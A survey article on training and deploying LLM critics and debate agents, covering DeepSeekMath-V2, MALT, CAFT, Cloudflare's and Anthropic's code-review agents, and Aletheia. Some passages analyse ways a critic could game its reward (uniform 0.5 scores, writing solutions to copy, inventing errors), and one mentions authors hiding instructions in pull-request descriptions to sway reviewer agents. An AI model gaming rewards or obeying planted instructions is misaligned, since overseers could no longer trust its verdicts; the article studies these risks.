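The 4-billion-parameter agents also revised their answers more sensibly. The share of answers that changed from wrong to right during the debate rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and the share that changed from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

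It is less clear that the agents became better critics. A language model graded the correctness of their critiques at 0.78 out of 3 with ordinary training and 0.88 with SDRL. On AIME 2024, the grade barely changed (0.46 to 0.47), yet the share of answers that changed from wrong to right more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.7%. This is to be expected when the reward depends only on the final answer, because the model gets +1 for recognizing or rebuilding the right solution, however badly it explains what was wrong with the other solution.

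A vote among more answers might also do better than the debate. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues took a vote among 32 answers from the SDRL-trained 8-billion-parameter model (four on MATH500). The vote averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for the debate. This isn't a matched comparison, because the debate produced only ten responses per problem and the two tests used different software.

Outside mathematics, the training mostly stopped debate from lowering scores. On four sets of questions about common sense, medicine and people's preferences, debate lowered the ordinary model's average from 71.9% to 70.7%, while the SDRL model's average rose from 73.6% to 73.8%. When the agents debated news summaries, the summaries' word overlap with the reference fell in each round, with or without SDRL.

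### Rewarding the critic

A developer who wants good critiques can reward them directly, most simply by paying the critic for a correct verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* started this way. Its critic reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs, and the critic's reward was:

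1 − |critic's score − mathematicians' score|

This reward is flawed because it doesn't depend on the problems the critic lists. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its third step is false. A critic that gives it 0 but objects instead to the fifth step, which is sound, still earns the full reward, and a solver that followed the critique would change the wrong step. A critic could also earn at least half the maximum reward on every proof by always giving a score of 0.5.

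DeepSeek addressed this by checking the critic's findings. Mathematicians graded a set of critiques on whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade critiques the same way. The critic's new reward multiplied the old one by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with a worthless list of problems gets no reward.

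The average grade for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, so some of the increase may reflect its biases rather than more accurate critiques. Grades from mathematicians who had no part in training would be better evidence.

The same critic then trained the model that writes the proofs. That model had to follow each proof with an assessment of it, in the critic's format, and its reward was:

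0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its assessment)

A model that writes a hopeless proof and calls it perfect gets a reward of 0. If it accurately describes the fatal flaw instead, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore gains a little by being honest about a bad proof, but much more by fixing it.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for the critic to find. DeepSeek had the critic read each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every problem it reported. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score held up, the proof was labeled with that score. If no reported problem held up, the proof was labeled 1, the top score. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the mathematicians entirely,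 and DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with the mathematicians' judgments. A flawed proof would still enter the training data labeled as perfect if the critic missed its errors on every reading.

The final model both writes and criticizes its proofs, so the gain is in a single solver. On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, its proofs improved substantially as it had more chances to revise them using its own assessments. The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement depends on the meta-verifier.

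Another way to train a critic is to reward it when the solver gets the right answer after reading its critique. This measures whether the critique was useful, and it penalizes a critic for talking the solver out of a right answer. But a critic could earn the reward by writing out a complete solution for the solver to copy, which makes it a second solver. It could also invent an error in a wrong solution, prompt the solver to start again, and be rewarded when the new attempt succeeds. A check like the meta-verifier's would catch the invented error, and a filter that removes the final answer from the critique would make copying harder.

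### Training solver, critic and reviser together

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith et al., 2024) used this second kind of reward to train three agents at once, all starting as copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The first writes a solution, the second criticizes it, and the third reads both and writes the final answer.

Assigning credit to each agent is difficult because only the final answer can be checked. *MALT* handles this by sampling a tree. With three samples at each stage, one question produces three solutions, nine critiques and 27 final answers. A final answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A critique's score is the average score of the final answers that followed it, and a solution's score is the average score of its critiques.

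Suppose a reviser reaches the right final answer in two of three attempts after reading one critique of a solution, and in one of three after reading another critique of the same solution. The critiques have values of 2/3 and 1/3. The system counts a critique as good if its value is above 0.5, so only the first is good. The two form a pair, from which the critic learns to prefer the first. The comparison is fair in that both critiques address the same solution. If the reviser fixes the solution whatever the critic writes, both critiques count as good and there is no pair to learn from.

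The cutoff can hide useful differences between critiques on hard problems, where a good critique may matter most. If the best critique leads to a right answer one time in three and the others never do, all of them count as bad, and the critic learns nothing from the difference.

Each agent first learns to imitate the good examples for its role. The critic and the reviser then train on pairs of good and bad examples. The solver skips this step because it didn't improve the solver. Motwani and colleagues report relative gains over a single untrained model of 15.7% on MATH, 7.4% on GSM8K and 9.4% on CommonsenseQA. Relative gains are larger than the same gains in percentage points. For example, a model that went from 50% to 55% would have a relative gain of 10%.

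At test time, the three agents run three times and the system takes a vote, so the headline gains combine the effects of training, two extra stages and voting. They don't show how much a trained critic adds to an otherwise identical pipeline.

*Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) focuses on the order in which turns are trained, because a critique helps more as the reviser becomes more skilled. In its idealized form, the paper's method, DPSDP, works backward. It optimizes the last turn first, then the turn before it on the assumption that the improved last turn will follow, and so on back to the first answer. *MALT*, by contrast, measures a critique by what the untrained reviser does with it.

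At each turn, DPSDP changes the starting model's probabilities according to:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(Q/β)

Here Q is the expected final reward after a given response, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. For example, two critiques might start out equally likely, with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.3. If β is 0.5, the difference in expected reward divided by β is 1, so the better critique becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other, and their probabilities go from 50% each to 73% and 27%. A smaller β would favor the better critique more strongly, but would also magnify any error in the estimate of Q.

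### Learning from written critiques

An agent may learn more from a written critique that explains which rule it broke than from the correct action alone. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* with agents that serve airline and retail customers or shop in a simulated store.

Suppose an agent changes a customer's order before confirming who the customer is. The corrected action is to ask for an email address. A critique would add that the shop's policy requires an identity check before any change, a rule that applies to many other situations.

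In Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), a student model first attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every step and writes a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds a message that the step was wrong. From this text, the student learns to write the critique and then the corrected action. It also learns to repeat its correct steps, but these get a tenth of the weight in training.

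The main baseline used the same attempts and the same expert's corrections, but replaced each mistake with the corrected action and left out the critique. The table shows the share of new tasks that each student completed.

| Tasks and student | Before training | Corrected actions | Critiques only | Critiques and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
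| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.7% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 54.6% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 31.6% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

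Critiques with corrections beat corrected actions in all eight rows, by 8.4 points on average. Without the one row that gained 27 points, the average is 5.6 points. The tests used 60 service tasks and 100 shopping requests, so a difference of a point or two means little, but eight results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance.

The students that trained only on critiques also beat the baseline in every row, although they never practiced the corrected action. This shows that learning to explain a mistake can change what an agent does later. It doesn't prove that explanation works better than demonstration, because a critique often describes the right action in words.

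The whole gain is in the solver working alone. After training, the student acts without an expert, and nobody asks it to criticize itself.

The expert had information that the students lacked, including the reference actions and the criteria for success. When the expert didn't have this information, the three smaller students' completion rate on service tasks was 7.5 percentage points lower on average. Two of them then did worse than the baseline that learned corrected actions from an informed expert (34.2% against 35.9%, and 44.7% against 49.7%). Good critiques seem to have depended heavily on knowing the right answer, even for the largest student, which acted as its own expert and improved from its own critiques only after seeing the answers.

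Imitating the expert's successful attempts was riskier than CAFT. It did slightly better for two of the three smaller students on service tasks. On shopping tasks, it left all three at 15% to 19%, worse than before training, because they copied the expert's searching but kept searching until they ran out of turns. Critiques of a student's own attempts avoid this because they address the mistakes the student makes.

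*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares critiques given to a solver as it works with critiques used in training. The critic, Agent-RRM, is Qwen3-8B trained on judgments by gpt-oss-120b. It reads an agent's whole attempt, without seeing the correct answer, and writes a critique and a score from 0 to 1. The solver was also Qwen3-8B. The table gives the solver's average score over 12 benchmarks of web research, factual questions and mathematics, calculated from the published results.

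| Solver | Critic at test time | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 43.4% |
| Untrained, second attempt after a critique | Yes | 49.1% |
| Trained on correct answers | No | 52.3% |
| Trained on correct answers and the critic's scores | No | 55.9% |
| Trained on both, with practice at revising after critiques | No | 58.1% |

The untrained solver scored higher with critiques on all 12 benchmarks, by as much as 10.9 points on one set of factual questions. The solver itself didn't change, so the improvement is in how the solver and critic perform together. It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the critiques, because there was no control in which the solver tried again without one. On AIME 2024, the gain from 46.7% to 56.7% amounts to three problems.

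The solvers worked without a critic after training, so the gains reflect improvement in the solvers themselves. Adding the critic's scores to the reward raised results by 3.6 points on average, and adding practice with written critiques raised them by another 2.2. Fan and colleagues gave the scores a weight of 0.3. On the two benchmarks where they varied the weight, results began to decline at 0.5, perhaps because the reward then put too much emphasis on the critic's assessment of the reasoning and too little on getting the answer right.

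### Debates as training data

All the training methods so far rely on correct answers or expert judgments at some point. A debate among copies of a model could supply training data without either, if the agents' final majority answer is good enough to serve as the label.

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, trained six open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters this way. They first changed the debate prompt because agents often copied a peer's wrong answer. This happened in 28% of debates among three copies of the smallest model. The new prompt told each agent to state why its own answer could be wrong, name a flaw in two peers' reasoning, and change its answer only if it added a new step. They then trained a single model on the results, rewarding it mostly for matching the group's answer and otherwise for brevity and correct formatting. The table shows averages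 over the six models.

| Benchmark | Original model | Debate of three | Trained model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (harder word problems) | 57.6% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| GSM8K | 80.8% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

After training, the solver working alone matched or beat the debate on average, using a fraction of the compute. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K. Srivastava and colleagues found that its training examples relied too much on shortcuts. Most of the benefit came from the first round of training, and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters got worse after a second round.

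In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also trained on the responses that lost the debate. After each one-round debate among three copies of a model, the model learned to prefer responses that agreed with the majority to those that didn't. With one version of this training, accuracy on MATH rose from 32.8% to 59.7% for a debate among copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 22.9% to 46.0% for a single copy.

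Preference training on labels from a debate improved a single agent more than similar training on labels from a simple vote. The advantage was 1.4 to 14.4 points, and it held for all four models on both MATH and GSM8K. The debate training text also included the peers' reasoning, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

Using correct answers as training labels did not consistently work better than using the majority answers from debates. When agents were rewarded only for matching the label, debates among the trained Llama-3.1-8B agents scored 48.6% on MATH with correct answers as labels and 44.8% with majority answers. On GSM8K, they scored 83.2% with correct answers and 84.2% with majority answers.

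Despite this, agreement may not be a safe substitute for correctness. Before training, the Llama-3.1-8B debates were right on only a third of the MATH test questions. If the training questions were about as hard, most of the labels were wrong, so the model must have learned something useful from the majority's responses other than which answers were correct.

Part of the improvement came from learning to finish within the limit of 256 tokens per response, since many of the agents' first attempts contained no readable answer. On GPQA, training raised the smallest model's score from 0.5% to 16.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted without the token limit and that most came from better reasoning, but these figures still exaggerate how much the models learned about the problems themselves.

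A wrong label is most harmful when a minority had the right answer, because training then teaches the model to prefer the majority's mistake. A minority often had the right answer in the debates described in the previous section. Repeating the process could make such mistakes harder to notice, since the agents will agree more whether or not they are right. After training, copies of the smallest model ended 43.4% of their GSM8K debates in unanimous agreement, up from 13.4%. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a model's existing biases.

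Agreement is probably a reasonable label for questions the model usually gets right, where it mainly teaches the model to be consistent. For harder questions, agreement needs an outside check. Testing the model on even a few hundred questions with known answers, kept out of training, would show whether accuracy is rising along with agreement.

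## Critique in software, mathematics and research work

A change to a large program, a new proof or a draft paper rarely has a known correct answer to compare it with. Code can pass every test and still fail in use, and a reviewer can nearly always find something more to improve in a paper. This makes the rates in the first section hard to measure. A company that runs critics on real work can count how often they object and how often the author changes something. But it learns about a missed error only if the error causes trouble later, and it may never learn that an objection was wrong if the author accepted it.

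### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, first tried several existing AI code review tools. They worked fairly well but weren't flexible enough for a company of its size. It then gave a language model the changed lines of code and asked it to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the output included vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

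The company then divided the job among up to seven reviewing agents, which read each change an engineer proposes (known as a merge request or pull request). They cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's internal engineering rules, and whether the instructions for coding agents are up to date. Each agent can open other files and search the codebase, and it labels each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion.

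The reviewers' instructions also list what to leave out. The security reviewer, for example, should ignore theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions and problems in code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts, but it doesn't report comparing prompts with and without them.

At Cloudflare, a coordinating agent reads all the findings from the specialist agents. It merges duplicates, decides how serious each problem is, and drops findings that look speculative or wrong, checking the source code when a finding is uncertain. Cloudflare used its most expensive models for this job (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4) and cheaper ones for the specialists. The expensive models accounted for about 52% of the cost, so judging the findings cost roughly as much as producing them.

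The system blocks a merge over a single critical finding but not over a single warning. If engineers reply that they won't fix a finding, the system treats it as settled. If they disagree with the finding, the coordinator reads their reasons and either closes the thread or argues back. Engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass".

The author of a change could also try to influence the reviewers by hiding instructions in the change's description. Cloudflare removes the tags that would let such text pass for part of the coordinator's prompt.

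Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. Half of the reviews took less than 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, but engineers usually pushed fixes and triggered another review, so the average cost per merge request was about $3.25. Changes of up to ten lines normally got one general reviewer and the coordinator, at an average of 20 cents. Full reviews cost $1.68, and any change that touched security-sensitive files got one, whatever its size.

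The reviewers averaged 1.2 findings per review. The table shows how many findings each specialist produced and what share of them were critical, a share calculated from Cloudflare's counts.

| Reviewer | Findings | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 4.0% |
| Engineering rules | 9,654 | 2.3% |
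| Instructions for coding agents | 6,878 | 0.3% |
| Releases | 745 | 2.6% |

Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, but by its own counts the code quality reviewer's share was twice as high. The counts add up to 145,207, while Cloudflare gives a total of 159,103. The missing findings may come from the general reviewer for small changes, which isn't listed. These discrepancies matter little for judging the design, but they make the exact figures unreliable.

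None of these numbers shows how many findings were right. Cloudflare is proudest that engineers used "break glass" only 288 times, in 0.6% of merge requests, but this rate doesn't measure false alarms. Most merge requests were probably never blocked, so there was nothing to override. Engineers can also break glass for an urgent fix before the review has started. And an engineer who gets a false critical finding may find it easier to disagree in the thread or make a needless change. To estimate precision, Cloudflare could ask experienced engineers to check a random sample of findings. To estimate how many bugs the review catches, it would have to plant bugs or trace later failures to the changes that caused them.

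Cloudflare lists errors that its reviewers regularly miss. They lack the reasons for a system's current design, can't confirm that every program relying on a changed interface has been updated, and overlook bugs that depend on the exact timing of events. In each case the evidence lies outside the text the critic reads, so a more capable critic given the same text might not do much better.

### Anthropic's bug hunters and verifiers

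Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the team that builds it has a harder version of the problem. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes several layers of checks. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Verifier agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate security review also runs, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge.

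*Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for the version it sells, adds that each bug hunter looks for a different class of problem and that the verification step checks suspected bugs against the code's actual behavior. The hunters can therefore report bugs they are unsure about, as long as the verifiers reject the false ones.

Voting helps with ordinary findings, which a single verifier usually judges correctly, but it makes the most difficult bugs slightly easier to lose. In an invented example, three verifiers vote and two have to agree. If each would accept a false finding 30% of the time, the vote lets it through 22% of the time. If each would recognize a real bug 80% of the time, the vote keeps it 90% of the time. But if the bug is subtle and each verifier would recognize it only 40% of the time, the vote keeps it 35% of the time.

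A classifier assigns each change to a risk tier, which determines how many people must approve it. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the team's account, documentation and features for internal use can merge without anyone's approval if the automated reviews pass. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest code needs it from two. New features normally go to Anthropic's employees first, behind a switch that the team can turn off quickly.

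The team reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that had to be reverted (undone after merging) fell by more than 40%. This measures something that matters, which most accounts of AI review don't, but a great deal besides the reviewer changed between the two periods. The share of reverts could fall with no improvement in the code if engineers split their work into smaller changes, or turned off faulty features instead of reverting them. The number of reverts may even have risen, since twice as many pull requests at 60% of the old rate would mean 20% more reverts.

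Anthropic published other figures when it released the commercial version. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the new reviewer. This shows that the agents found something to say about changes that busy colleagues had only skimmed. It doesn't show that the comments were correct, since a critic that complained about everything would score 100%.

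ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'* quotes Anthropic as saying that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, and gives a price of $15 to $25 per review. The first figure probably understates the errors, because marking a finding takes effort and an engineer can ignore it or comply instead. The price is more than ten times Cloudflare's average. There is no public comparison of the two reviewers on the same code, so it's unclear whether Anthropic's finds enough additional bugs to justify the higher price.

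### When two agents can't finish

Human authors ignore trivial comments, but agents tend to act on all of them, and each fix triggers another review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes the most striking case in the team's account, a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night.

@IT reports that when the team checked the history of the code the reviewer kept flagging, about 59% of it had been there at the first review. The reviewer was mostly finding old problems a few at a time, not new bugs introduced by the fixes. The other 41% had changed since the first review, presumably in many cases because of the reviewer's own comments. One pass over a long piece of work catches only some of the errors a model can catch, so a clean second review is weak evidence that the work is sound.

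The team then changed its rules for repeated reviews. Among other changes, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the approach, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's response to the team's account.

| Internal pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
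| Average number of reviews | 2.08 | 1.32 |

Limiting the number of rounds would produce much of this improvement, and so would a reviewer that failed to report real bugs, so the team also tracks how many known bugs the reviewer catches. These bugs come from pull requests that caused incidents or reverts, and engineers who knew the code confirmed what each bug was and where. The team runs the reviewer on this collection every day and scores any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model on the whole set. To measure noise, the team sorts the reviewer's comments by whether people fixed the problem, called the comment wrong, said the behavior was intended, or decided it was fine.

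This is the most useful part of the process for other developers to copy, because it turns past failures into something close to an answer key. However, the collection includes only bugs that somebody noticed. The team also has no automatic control yet to require more human approvals when reverts or incidents increase, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

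Cloudflare handles repeated reviews differently, by giving its coordinator the comments it made earlier and telling it whether the engineer resolved them. This avoids repetition, but memory can make a critic too lenient, as it did on one problem in *ProofCouncil*. A fresh critic, with no memory of earlier reviews, can keep finding new objections indefinitely. A sensible compromise might be to have the coordinator track the old findings and a fresh agent read the final version once, reporting only serious problems.

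### Claude's reviews checked by other models

Paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, so five copies of Claude share any blind spot Claude has. He adds a review by a model from another company (Codex, Grok or Gemini), and Claude then checks each of that model's findings against the code.

His logs from five weeks include 51 of these second reviews on changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. The bugs Claude had missed included a refund that the program counted twice after a timeout, and a file path that let one user read another's files.

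Paddo calls this a signal and not a benchmark, and lists several reasons for caution. He changed some of the code between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may be new. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and he only spot-checked them.

A bigger problem is that paddo didn't run a second review by Claude for comparison. Anthropic's fifty-round case suggests that another pass by the same model would have found some of these bugs. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a second GPT-5.4 review helped nearly as much as adding one by Claude. Claude also decided which findings were real in paddo's setup, so if it misunderstood the code, the count could be too high or too low. His advice to add a different model is still reasonable, since it takes one extra call, but it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from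 the model being different.

### Proofs that pass their verifier

Mathematicians have a stricter standard than programmers because one false step can invalidate a proof. They also have fewer automatic checks, unless someone translates the proof into a formal language that a program can verify.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that works in ordinary mathematical language. A generator writes a candidate proof and a verifier looks for flaws. A reviser corrects small flaws and returns the proof to the verifier, but if the flaws are fatal, the generator starts again. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proof or the system gives up. All three agents run on Gemini, so the verifier's advantage comes from reading the proof separately from the reasoning that produced it.

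In a companion paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the researchers ran the system on 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions for human experts to read, 12 of which they couldn't clearly grade. Here is what they made of the other 200:

| Experts' judgment | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
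| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that missed its point | 50 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

So two thirds of the gradable proofs that had passed the system's own check were wrong. The verifier was still of some use. Excluding the 12 unclear cases, the system delivered no correct proof for 625 problems, and for 78% of those it delivered no proof at all. The problems were so hard that correct proofs were rare, and even a fairly strict verifier will then pass more wrong proofs than correct ones.

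The 50 misread problems are a different kind of failure. Each proof was valid, so a verifier that checked only the steps had no error to find. The generator had interpreted the question in a way that made it easier, often trivial, and the verifier accepted that interpretation. A critic could look for this by writing down the question's intended meaning before reading the proof, or by treating a very short answer to a famous open problem as suspicious.

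Some of the 13 useful results were solutions already in the literature, and only five appeared to be new solutions that the system found by itself. The experts had to check correctness, meaning and novelty, and the loop did little to reduce their work on the last two.

### Feedback on research papers

Critiques of research papers usually go to a person, who decides what to do with them. No correct set of comments exists to compare them with, so early studies compared them with human reviewers' comments. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) cites a study in which 30% to 39% of GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's, about the same as the 28% to 35% overlap between two human reviewers. Because reviewers agree so little, matching their overlap is an easy standard to meet, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4's other comments were any good.

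A more direct test is whether authors act on the feedback. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a randomized experiment with 31,020 preprints, in which AI feedback raised the share of authors who revised their paper within a month by 12.55% relative to a control group. If 10% would have revised without the feedback, about 11.3% would have revised with it. The effect was larger for authors with less access to colleagues who could comment. Because the experiment assigned feedback at random, it gives much better evidence of cause and effect than the companies' before-and-after figures. However, it measured whether authors revised their papers, which doesn't establish that the papers improved.

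Using several agents can help when a paper is too long for one. In MARG, an early system, each agent read part of the paper, and 29% of the comments were generic, compared with 60% for a single GPT-4 agent. Models can now read much longer texts at once, so this reason for dividing the work is probably weaker.

It's less clear that the agents should debate. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* reports a pre-registered experiment (the researchers fixed their plan before they collected the data) on 44 meta-analyses in economics, which are papers that combine the results of many earlier studies. The meta-analysis authors ranked a single model's critique above the critiques from two debate systems, one of which used about 30 times as many tokens.

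This is a small sample from one type of paper, and authors may prefer comments that are easy to address over those that find the deepest flaw. Even so, the result weakens the case for debate, which ought to help with open-ended feedback because agents can't simply vote on a critique and a paper gives them plenty to disagree about. One possible explanation is that agents discussing a paper drop the sharp, specific objections a single reader might make and settle on points they all accept, just as discussion makes their answers more alike. The ranking alone can't confirm this.

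A bad comment probably does less harm here than in an automated loop, because an author who knows the subject can ignore it. In systems that carry out research from first idea to finished paper, an agent makes the revisions, and *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) warns that poorly validated reviews can misdirect them. The Claude Code team saw a mild version of this problem when its agents worked through every trivial comment.

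### Reviews that check too little

Having a reviewer in the system doesn't guarantee a thorough review. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in records of failed tasks from several popular multi-agent systems. They fall into three groups: poor specification of the task and the agents' roles, breakdowns between agents, and problems with verification. Verification problems made up just over a fifth of the recorded failures. They included runs that stopped too early, runs with a missing or incomplete check, and runs in which the check itself was wrong.

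One example comes from ChatDev, which gives agents roles in a small software company. When asked for a chess game, the agents wrote a program that broke the rules of chess in a way anyone would have noticed after trying a few moves. It still passed review, because the reviewing agent checked that the code would compile but didn't run the game or compare it with the rules.

The systems ran on models that are now old, and a newer agent might well think of playing the game. The count is also partly a matter of judgment, because nearly every failed task contains an earlier mistake that a better check could have caught, and the failure can be blamed on either the mistake or the check. Catching the chess program's faults wouldn't have fixed them if the programming agent couldn't write a working version.

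The example shows why an approval means little unless the critic also reports what it tested. If ChatDev's reviewer had reported only that the code compiled, which was true, a developer would have known to try the game. Similarly, the Claude Code team gives Claude a test, a build, or a screenshot to compare with the design, and has it show the output.

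## Testing whether critique is worth its cost

Cloudflare and Anthropic have published many figures about their reviewing agents, but neither has shown how well its coding agents would perform without critics for the same money. A developer who has a few hundred tasks with known answers can run that comparison. The results also show what each extra correct answer costs, which matters because a critique loop that improves accuracy may still be too expensive.

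### A test procedure

1. Choose the tasks and fix the scoring.
2. Run one attempt, self-correction, a majority vote and the critique loop on the same tasks. Give the vote as much compute as the loop.
3. Run the loop again with irrelevant messages in place of the critiques.
4. Split the results by difficulty.
5. For every first answer, record whether it was right, whether the critic flagged it, whether the solver changed it, and whether the new answer was right.
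6. Compare the methods question by question with a paired test.

Scoring errors can be as large as the gain from critique. Yang and colleagues had three open models judge every answer submitted in the Argonne experiment. Two judges disagreed on 3.4% to 5.8% of all answers, depending on the pair, and on 5.3% to 9.7% of the answers that the pipeline and the shared discussion gave to the hardest problems. A person should therefore check the disputed answers before anyone relies on a gain of two or three points.

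Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a gain:

| The loop does better than | This rules out |
|---|---|
| One attempt | The loop as a whole does nothing or does harm |
| Self-correction | The gain comes only from giving the solver another try |
| A majority vote with equal compute | The gain comes only from generating more answers |
| The loop with irrelevant messages | The gain comes only from a longer prompt and a request to revise |

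A comparison at equal compute should match how much compute each method uses, not just the limit each is given. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) let a vote among three answers and a two-agent debate each generate up to 960 tokens per question. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, Llama-3.1-8B typically generated 26 tokens for a vote and 518 for a debate. Each call to the model also included about 2,000 tokens of source text, and the debate made seven calls while the vote made three. The debate therefore used about 2.4 times as much compute, and a vote among seven answers would have been a fairer comparison.

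A badly configured baseline can also make a loop look good. On the GSM8K math problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 74.7% with the vote and 79.3% with debate, but 90.7% with one attempt. The single attempt used the model's most likely next word at each step, while the votes used random sampling, which led to some garbled arithmetic and missing answers. Compared only with the vote, debate would have seemed to help. Each method should have its own settings, tuned on questions outside the test.

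The control with irrelevant messages, which Bertalanič and Fortuna used in their debates, should use messages as long as the real critiques. Irrelevant text can distract a model and make the real critiques look better than they are, so the test also needs a self-correction control, which adds no outside text.

Average results across all tasks can hide a large gain on hard tasks and a loss on easy ones. Evaluators should rate difficulty before running the methods, using the benchmark's own levels or the solver's success rate on earlier attempts. If "hard" means that the solver's first answer in the test was wrong, accuracy on hard tasks starts at zero and can only go up, so any second attempt will seem to help.

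The records from step 5 supply the rates in the first section's formula. Yang and colleagues also use them to calculate repairs minus damage per 1,000 reviews. The earlier estimates for their experiment give roughly 20 for the separate reviewer and 55 for the shared discussion. This figure is convenient to track over time, as long as the separate counts of repairs and damage stay available.

The paired test uses only the questions on which two methods differ. In Hu and colleagues' results for Llama on 300 MuSiQue questions, debate scored 43.7% and the vote 40.3%. Debate alone was right on 47 questions and the vote alone on 37. If the methods were equally good, each of these 84 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. So the 3.3-point lead is weak evidence that debate is better. A test would need about 2,000 questions to detect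 a real difference of that size four times out of five, assuming the methods disagreed at the same rate. Rerunning the same 300 questions would show how much the results vary between runs, but it wouldn't replace testing on new ones.

### What an extra solved problem costs

The last column gives the extra tokens used per additional problem solved, calculated from the Argonne experiment's reported results by dividing the extra tokens per problem by the extra share of problems solved. It compares retries with a single attempt, and the two critique designs with the single agent that retries.

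| Protocol | Tokens per problem | Solved | Tokens per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 18,385 | 56.8% | – |
| Single agent with retries | 48,123 | 78.8% | 135,000 |
| Pipeline with a separate reviewer | 400,351 | 85.2% | 5.5 million |
| Shared discussion | 616,499 | 89.2% | 5.5 million |

For the pipeline, the calculation is (400,351 − 48,123) / (0.852 − 0.788). Each extra problem solved under either design takes about 40 times as much compute as one solved by letting a single agent retry.

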